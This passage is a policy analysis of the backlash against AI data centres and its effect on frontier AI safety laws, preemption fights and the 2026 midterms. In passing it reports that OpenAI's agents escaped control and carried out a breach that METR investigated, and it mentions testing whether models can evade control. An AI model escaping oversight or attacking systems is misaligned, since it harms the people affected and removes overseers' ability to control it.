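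Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given another reason to expect short delays. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that progress in algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and outsiders had typically overestimated their training compute. If he is right, the table's middle column is more accurate than the right-hand one.

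Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The delay could therefore be longer, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If a 20% loss of compute made algorithmic progress 20% slower, the yearly gain would fall from sixfold to about 4.2-fold, and the total delay after one year would be about ten weeks instead of four. The delay would probably be shorter than that, since researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. A range of four to ten weeks seems fair for a loss this large.

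A delay of a few weeks could still be valuable if someone used it well. If a regulator made a company spend four weeks testing a dangerous model before release, the testers might find a problem. When zoning disputes delay the whole industry by four weeks, nobody gets extra time with a particular model, and the companies are still racing each other. Safety researchers would have a little longer to work before more capable systems arrived, but they would also have less compute.

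### What companies offer in return

Companies have responded to the opposition mostly with promises about money. Microsoft and Anthropic have made the best-known pledges, promising to cover the costs their data centres impose on the grid. Some towns now write financial commitments into law. Voters in Perry, Ohio, passed a measure requiring certain large data-centre developers to give the community financial guarantees if they want tax incentives.

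These concessions address a legitimate complaint, but they are unrelated to safety and won't slow AI much. Chips cost far more than electricity over the life of an AI data centre, so a frontier developer can pay higher rates without training smaller models. If the concessions remove opposition, construction will happen sooner.

"Paying for its own power" can also mean that a company builds its own generators, which might let it open a data centre sooner than if it waited for a grid connection. Neighbours avoid higher bills but may have to breathe the exhaust. Mahoney traces the current movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution around xAI's facility. That campaign is the closest local opponents have come to confronting a frontier developer directly, and their complaints were about pollution and the lack of public oversight.

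Local demands for openness about data centres could help AI safety. Builders often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Data Center Watch reports that anger over secret terms has led some states to restrict these agreements. If governments went further and published who uses every site above 20 megawatts, regulators would have a fairly complete list of the places where a company could train a frontier model, which they could use to check for undeclared training runs. At present, though, local rules on electricity and water give officials no reason to find out what the computers are doing.

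### Can permission to build depend on AI safety?

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, is the clearest attempt to make construction depend on AI rules. Building could resume only after Congress acted, so the companies' lobbyists would have a reason to want a law quickly.

The moratorium would give Congress a strong incentive to pass a law, but not necessarily a good law. The law would have to protect workers, household budgets and the environment as well as public safety, and tired legislators could meet the safety condition with vague provisions. Congress could also repeal the moratorium. A stronger moratorium would specify the safety requirements in advance, such as independent testing before release and the power to stop a training run.

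None of the state and local measures described above has such a condition. New York's study covers energy, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The legislature's rival bill adds electricity rates and labour protections. Data Center Watch's September survey of local rules lists siting, noise, electricity, water, environmental review and infrastructure.

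New York could in principle connect its two policies by refusing permits for any data centre whose main user has broken the RAISE Act, its law on frontier developers. But the company that applies for the permit is often a property developer that may not know who its tenants will be in five years, and the officials who issue permits specialise in environmental issues such as wetlands and air pollution, not AI. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it is unsettled whether the governor had the authority to suspend the permits, so a condition about AI models would probably face an even stronger legal challenge. Companies could also avoid the rule by building in another state, so it might work better in a state they can't easily do without, such as Virginia or Texas.

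### Distrust, local grievance or a useful brake

Garimella thinks the fight over data centres is mainly about distrust of the technology industry. He points out that the complaints with the weakest evidence produce the most anger. Moratoria in places where no data centre has been proposed also fit his view. He accepts that foreign governments have probably amplified some of the opposition, but he rejects the industry's suggestion that China manufactured it.

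Others see opposition to data centres as an ordinary local grievance. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Some of the measures that passed in November also specify acres, megawatts and gallons, which people would hardly need to do if they only wanted to express distrust of technology companies.

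Each explanation is probably true of some people, and the mixture matters for companies deciding what to offer. Opposition based on local grievances should fade where a company pays all its costs, while opposition based on distrust will persist, and campaigners might be able to direct it towards the models themselves. Comparing towns where companies have kept their promises on bills with similar towns where they haven't would help to separate the two, but the pledges are too recent for that.

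People who want AI to slow down may not care why their neighbours object to data centres, as long as the objections work. Their hopes rose in November, when Wall Street analysts predicted that Democratic victories would slow construction in parts of the country, as CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported. But a useful slowdown would have to be much larger than anything local opponents have achieved so far. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, AI would still advance at about 62% of its current pace. The slowdown would be larger if a lack of compute held back research, and smaller if companies kept putting better chips in their existing buildings. Only a national government could impose a halt like that, and companies would then have a strong reason to build abroad unless it also imposed strict export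 controls. Masley said that a national halt combined with such controls would change his mind.

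## Tracing safety laws back to public pressure

People who stop a data centre can usually point to the application they defeated. It is much harder to tell whether public hostility produced the laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted between September 2025 and July 2026, which bind frontier developers directly. The backlash grew throughout those months, but so did AI's abilities and lobbying by specialists, and any of these could explain the laws.

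### How public opinion might become law

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares how several rich countries made their rules on corporate takeovers. When voters ignored the subject, which Culpepper calls *quiet politics*, managers usually got the rules they wanted. Legislators deferred to the managers' expertise, and committees of insiders did much of the drafting. Once voters start to care, as they have about executive pay, business loses much of this advantage because politicians can win votes by opposing business.

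If Culpepper is right, AI companies can expect lenient rules on frontier AI until the subject draws wide public attention. Data centres already draw that attention, but it may not lead to stricter frontier rules, since a voter can follow a zoning fight closely and never hear about an incident-reporting rule.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied *focusing events*, which are sudden, uncommon and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed a law in 1990. Such events mostly help groups that already have a proposal ready.

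Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page are more pessimistic about voters' influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes with the preferences of average Americans, affluent Americans and organised interest groups. After they controlled for the preferences of the other two groups, those of average citizens had almost no effect on policy. Critics reply that average and affluent Americans agree on most issues, so their influence is hard to separate statistically, and average voters often get what they want anyway. The finding suggests that whether a popular AI bill passes will depend on whether the industry fights it.

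Testing these accounts against a particular law starts with finding out who drafted it and when. If specialists wrote the text before most people cared, the public didn't shape its contents, though it may have helped the law to pass. Legislators' own explanations are also useful, although politicians like to say that they listened to voters. The timing of cuts is better evidence, because it shows whether public concern protected provisions that lobbyists wanted removed. The hardest step is judging whether the law would still have passed with the same sponsors and lobbyists but no revolt against data centres.

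### California's veto and its second attempt

Specialists wrote SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Its official co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the original bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to review developers' annual certifications.

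Wiener cut the bill heavily that August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division and moved its main duties to an existing agency. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a company that neglected its safety plan would pay nothing if neither resulted.

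Some of the amendments made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and auditors to follow binding regulations. Calvin credited the changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support but still objected to some of the powers over auditing, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

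This was quiet politics in Culpepper's sense, even though the technology press covered it heavily. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public "a false sense of security." He also agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

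Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, blamed the veto on the industry's money. In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), the group said that 80% of voters nationally supported the bill. That figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from a sponsor, but even real support on that scale was little threat to Newsom while AI was such a low priority for voters.

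Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the earlier bill, SB 1047, don't fully explain his decision, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to developers of the largest models. The new bill differed mainly in requiring less of companies and drawing fewer objections from them. Wiener took the narrower bill directly to the big AI companies, worked with Newsom's office and followed the report of the governor's expert group. Anthropic backed it near the end, and OpenAI and Meta didn't publicly oppose it, according to a news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025), *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*.

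SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Law Commentary, *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*). The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek civil penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025). But the law does not require audits, impose a duty of reasonable care or create new liability for harm. A version from the summer of 2025 would have required outside audits, but that requirement was dropped before Newsom signed the bill.

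SB 53 would probably have passed without public pressure. Newsom had promised to work on a replacement when he vetoed SB 1047, his experts supplied the ideas, and the strongest opponents had stopped fighting it. That pressure seems to have mattered mainly in the fight over the federal ban.

### New York's retreat and Illinois's advance

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a much tougher form than the one that became law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul then negotiated changes with the sponsors that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

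She made those cuts in the second half of 2025, while anger about data centres was helping Democrats win elections in other states. That anger evidently didn't protect the bill. The final law still has advantages over California's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and their duties begin on 1 January 2027.

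Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely modelled on its two predecessors, with one major addition, a requirement that large frontier developers pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework, unless the company made them in good faith. The law gives injured people no new right to sue.

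| Law | Main duties of large developers | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan, reasonable care, outside audits, liability for severe harm | Lost its new regulator and most early penalties in August 2024 |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a risk framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No audits, liability or duty of care |
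| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a risk framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Faster reporting than SB 53, but no ban on risky releases |
| SB 315, from January 2027 | The same duties as the RAISE Act in outline, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Strictest of the laws in force or about to be |

The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to anintent. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, while trade groups criticised it, Particle News reported. Gilens and Page would expect a bill that the main companies accept to pass easily, so the wide margins may not show that legislators were responding to an angry public.

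The companies' reasons for accepting it are less clear. They may have feared something worse, as Brad Carson's remark about "plan B" implies. Or they may have wanted states to copy one another's laws, so that a company could comply with all of them at once. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* supports the second explanation and concludes that the three states had in effect created a national standard. Lawmakers estimated that those states together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

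Some evidence suggests that local anger was not the main cause. Ohio and Wisconsin have had some of the fiercest data-centre fights in the country, but neither was among the three states with frontier AI laws when Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's. Illinois also acted two weeks before OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped, so that event can't explain the law. The audit requirement is the part most likely to have come from public pressure, because California dropped audits in 2025 and Illinois adopted them in 2026. However, an Illinois auditor checks whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, so a company with weak commitments could pass.

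California returned to AI audits after OpenAI's breach. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent organisations that can assess AI models by January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said more oversight was necessary as the public learned about the risks AI could pose to humanity, according to CIO Dive.

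Birkland's account fits SB 813 better than it fits the Illinois law. Sen. Jerry McNerney had introduced the bill in early 2025, and his office says it carries out a main recommendation of the governor's experts, so a proposal was waiting when the breach made the news. But developers can choose whether to use the new organisations. Keeping evaluators independent is also difficult in practice. To investigate the breach, the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the one that had carried out the attack.

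### How the ten-year ban died

Congress could override all of these state laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. The Senate version made states choose between broadband funding and their AI laws, as Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, complained.

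The proposed federal ban on state AI laws was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Many of them were defending their own powers, and would probably have objected to a federal ban on state laws about almost any subject.

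Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, mattered most in the final days. She objected over children's safety online and consumer privacy, and her state had the ELVIS Act to defend. In late June she made a deal with Cruz to shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt certain state laws, including those on child safety and on copying artists' voices.

Even exempt laws couldn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could ask a court to decide what that meant. Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, called the compromise a giveaway that would shield AI and social media companies from lawsuits and state regulation, IAPP reported. Within about a day, Blackburn abandoned the deal, citing "problems with the language." She then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban.

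Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the deal had collapsed, supporters gained nothing by voting for a ban that was already lost. Even Cruz voted to remove it. According to PBS, he said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. He had an obvious reason to say so, but if he was right, the states kept their powers because one senator changed her mind.

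Musicians and child-safety groups had far more influence than their numbers would suggest. Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* recounts that creative-industry groups had campaigned against the ban, and Blackburn had represented part of the Nashville area in the House. Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of his deal, which he said had protected both children and artists. Safety groups also lobbied, but the examples of laws worth saving that Cantwell gave in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* were about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

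### Overriding the states without Congress

Republican leaders tried again that November through the annual defence bill, as Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress described in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). They also considered adding preemption to a package of online safety bills. According to PYMNTS, one idea was to win over Blackburn by including the NO FAKES Act, a bill she had long wanted against deepfakes made without consent. The White House thus treated the grievances of musicians and parents as an obstacle it could remove with concessions.

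The defence bill passed without the ban. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, repeatedly pointed out. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers his objections through the next year. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order.

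Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The act dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, relies mostly on notifying people. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Colorado had its own doubts about the original law and had already delayed it, so the lawsuits may have only hastened the change. Still, the federal government got much of what it wanted in Colorado without a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

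By June, other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a statement that federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

### The Obernolte-Trahan drafts

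On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

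Critics disagreed about which laws the 269-page draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the state frontier laws would survive. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, warned that the draft threatened all state laws regulating models before deployment and said that protections for artists, civil rights and children were at risk.

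Opponents again put familiar harms first. A letter organised in May, during the talks, defended state laws on deepfakes and child safety (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). More than 200 state legislators from both parties then asked Congress to drop preemption, and progressives in Trahan's home state criticised her, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

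Trahan and Obernolte responded with a much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. With four co-sponsors, the bill had three Republican and three Democratic backers, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would still preempt state law, but only on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State laws protecting minors would survive, as would generally applicable laws. The preemption clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all named in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

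Parents' and musicians' worries helped save the states' frontier laws. A year later, the leading federal bill dealt with most of those worries but overrode the frontier laws. Drafters can break up an alliance against preemption by exempting the popular laws.

The exchange might still have been good for safety, because the FRONTIER Act would impose tougher duties than any state does. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verification body with access to unredacted material at any time. If that body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, a power that no state law gives anyone. The suspension could initially last up to 45 days, and developers that disobeyed it could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

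The bill also had weaknesses. It would accept a company's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a company could justify weak precautions with optimistic estimates. It would also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's law, and according to Jared Kaplan most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Trahan's office says the threshold could be raised by regulation but doesn't mention a power to lower it.

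### Congress after the election

After Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, the bill quickly got tougher. On 19 November Trahan proposed *floor preemption*, which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave stronger ones in place. Her updated version would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require developers to report near misses and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model. In Trahan (2026), *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, she wrote that the original requirements had once seemed the best she could hope for from a Republican Congress but were now "table stakes."

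This is the clearest case in which a lawmaker credits voters and the text changed to match. She strengthened her own bill within four months, with the election in between. She also cited other reasons, including feedback on the draft and the danger of AI systems improving themselves with little human help, and the summer's breach would have helped her case anyway. A quiet year might still have led to the FRONTIER Act, but probably not to floor preemption, which she had little reason to offer while Republicans controlled both chambers.

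None of it is law. The FRONTIER Act had not left committee, and unfinished bills expire when a new Congress starts in January. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that any new bill must survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). According to the Miami Herald, House Democrats had planned their own framework, and the Republican leader Steve Scalise still wanted federal preemption. If Trump and the Democrats agree on a bill, Democrats may have to give up floor preemption, and the frontier laws would again be the easiest thing to trade away.

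### Child safety as a comparison

Laws on harm to children passed faster than laws on catastrophic risk. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Three months later, the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. The family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and Newsom signed the bill on 13 October. The California Governor's Office (2025) listed it alongside SB 53. The law requires operators to have a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine.

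Congress moved quickly too. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 to 2, while House Republicans were preparing their ten-year ban on state AI laws.

These cases met every condition in Birkland's theory, with named victims, easily identified companies and a remedy that sponsors had already drafted. Public feeling still had limited influence. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children unless the company could show they weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the stricter bill might amount to a total ban.

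The laws have given governments little they could use against severe risks. Chatbot operators in California will send their annual reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention, while frontier developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal law's takedown rules, but that work won't teach its staff how to test whether a model can evade control. If child-safety rules required outside testing of models, the same auditors might later test for dangerous abilities, but SB 243 doesn't require it.

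Lawsuits may be the more useful legacy of the backlash. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Florida mother's claims against Character.AI go forward, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. If higher courts accept that idea, companies could be liable for other harms their models cause. SB 1047 would have imposed liability for catastrophes directly, and no frontier law since has done so.

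Child-safety campaigners have therefore helped frontier AI rules mostly by defending states' power to make them. This weakens the case for campaigning first on harm to children, at least for those who expect child-safety laws to expand into frontier regulation.

### Europe postpones its duties

Strict AI rules can loosen after they pass, as they did in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls medical equipment. Most of these duties were to start in August 2026 and the rest a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

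Companies had complained about cost and competitiveness, and the European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, which was largely true. But few voters follow technical standards or notice a change of dates in an amending law.

The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people. The ban started to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). In one law, European politicians acted within months against a harm that was easy to picture and gave companies more time to comply with duties that few people could describe.

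The postponement matters less for severe risks than it first appears, because it concerned particular uses of AI, while the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025. The postponement still counts against the hopeful view of the backlash, because it shows that a government can respond to public worry about AI with a narrow ban while relaxing the broader rules.

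### The White House accord

After fighting state AI rules for a year, the Trump administration turned to company pledges. On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to hire auditors before the standards they will check against are set.

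Whether the accord is a safety-relevant constraint depends on what the companies would have done without it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would get access similar to its own staff's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside assessors. The accord may have prompted both moves, but so may the July breach and the Illinois audits. The accord could change more at Meta and SpaceX.

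Earlier pledges have a mixed record. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, was 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but outsiders could not check, which is a weakness of pledges.

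Voluntary promises sometimes become binding. Companies were already publishing safety frameworks when California required them to. From January 2027, a developer that puts its accord commitments into its published framework could be fined in Illinois for materially false statements about whether it keeps those commitments. States would then be enforcing a White House agreement, which would be odd given that the administration has tried to override such laws.

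The accord may also be a low-effort response to public anger. It would be more than that if the January standards let an auditor fail a company and the White House then acted on the failure. It would harm safety if Trump vetoed the next version of the FRONTIER Act on the grounds that the companies had already agreed to enough.

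## Reading the 2026 elections: votes against AI and votes for safety

Five weeks after the White House signed its accord with the AI companies, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. By 6 November they had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026). They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) notes that many of these states are data-centre hotspots.

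On the same day, voters sided against data centres in all but one of the local ballot measures. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres also helped Democrats win. But votes for candidates are harder to read as a verdict on AI, because someone who voted against a Republican who liked data centres might have been voting against Republicans, high prices or President Trump. Even a vote cast only out of anger at a data centre doesn't show support for testing frontier models.

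### What the candidates promised

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to figures from the firm AdImpact cited by ABC News. Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoria. Republicans won some of those races, so several of their new governors must be among the 32.

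The promises were mostly about water, power and land. Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, and he said his pledge to fight data centres was critical to his victory because ranchers feared for their water. David Crowley, the Democrat who won Wisconsin's governorship, at first opposed any moratorium on data centres. After his Republican opponent attacked him for it, he backed a moratorium and called for abolishing the sales tax exemption for data centres.

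The clearest promises on model safety came in June from two Democrats competing for a House seat in New York. That race also attracted more AI money than any other.

### Where the money went

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Two rival networks led the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network runs one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

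Most of that money went into primaries. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on them. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

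This makes its record of wins hard to interpret. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs won all their safe races, but most of the PACs' money in competitive races went to losers. Supporting a safe candidate may earn a donor the goodwill of a future member of Congress, but the win doesn't show that the money changed any votes.

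Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, is more informative. Most of the Republicans lost, whichever network had backed them. If voters had been punishing candidates for wanting light regulation of AI, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than the others. The tally covers only a few races, and probably few voters knew who had paid for the advertisements. Still, the results suggest that a candidate's party mattered much more than which side of the AI industry supported them.

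### South Carolina and "Data Center Darline"

Leading the Future's most expensive competitive race in the general election was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator, Darline Graham. Her Democratic challenger, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Graham took in $4.5 million, but super PACs can't give money to candidates, so this was probably the same outside spending.

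Andrews's advertisements portrayed Graham as the president's puppet and said she cared more about promoting his data centre than about reducing people's living costs. Because they attacked her over Trump, prices and data centres together, nobody can tell from the result which issue persuaded people. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption." In his account, data centres mattered because voters saw builders getting tax breaks while their own bills rose.

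The $4.8 million may have hurt Graham by making the nickname more believable, or Leading the Future may have spent so much because she was already in trouble. Polls from before the nickname would help separate these explanations, as would comparing South Carolina's swing to the Democrats with the swing in similar states where data centres hardly came up.

In Ohio, Republican Senator Jon Husted was running against Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator. *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash Against AI* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a memo, leaked in August, that the Senate Republicans' campaign arm had addressed to the major AI companies. The memo warned that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians "will not go near the next one."

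Husted tried to protect himself by sponsoring the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. The bill didn't pass, and he lost the election. What other politicians believe about the role of data centres in his defeat may matter more than the actual cause, because a senator deciding how to vote next year will act on the popular explanation.

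### The safety candidate who lost to another safety candidate

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-authored the RAISE Act, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

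Bores's defeat is hard to attribute to AI industry money, because the side that wanted stronger safeguards spent nearly twice as much as the side that opposed him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence of whether voters wanted it. At most, it suggests that supporting safety rules did no serious harm to a candidate in a heavily Democratic district.

Leading the Future may have been trying to deter state AI bills rather than to elect a more sympathetic member of Congress. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the industry-backed super PACs as trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. A state legislator considering a frontier AI bill now knows that a co-author of one faced an $8.1 million campaign and lost, and may not care that the winner held similar views.

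Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." He had reason to look for consolation, but he may be right, since few congressional primaries draw so much attention to a state technology law. If the campaign did frighten legislators, fewer of them should sponsor frontier AI bills in 2027 than in 2026, especially if they hope to run for Congress.

### How many votes were about AI?

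Polls seem to contradict each other on how much AI drove votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which most voters called data centres a crucial or major factor.

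| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's votes | 1% AI |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| AP Voter Poll, election day | Most important issue facing the country | About 40% the economy, 30% the state of democracy |
| Exit polls, election day | Whether data centres were a factor in the vote | More than half said crucial or major |

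The AP figures come from PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. The low figures seem to come from questions that make people pick one issue, while the exit polls let them rate data centres separately. Reason adds that anger about data centres feeds anger about the cost of living, the most common answer in the NBC poll. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that over half of voters called data centres a major factor, but says they were not the most important issue. The American networks have usually shared one exit poll, so these results may well come from the same interviews.

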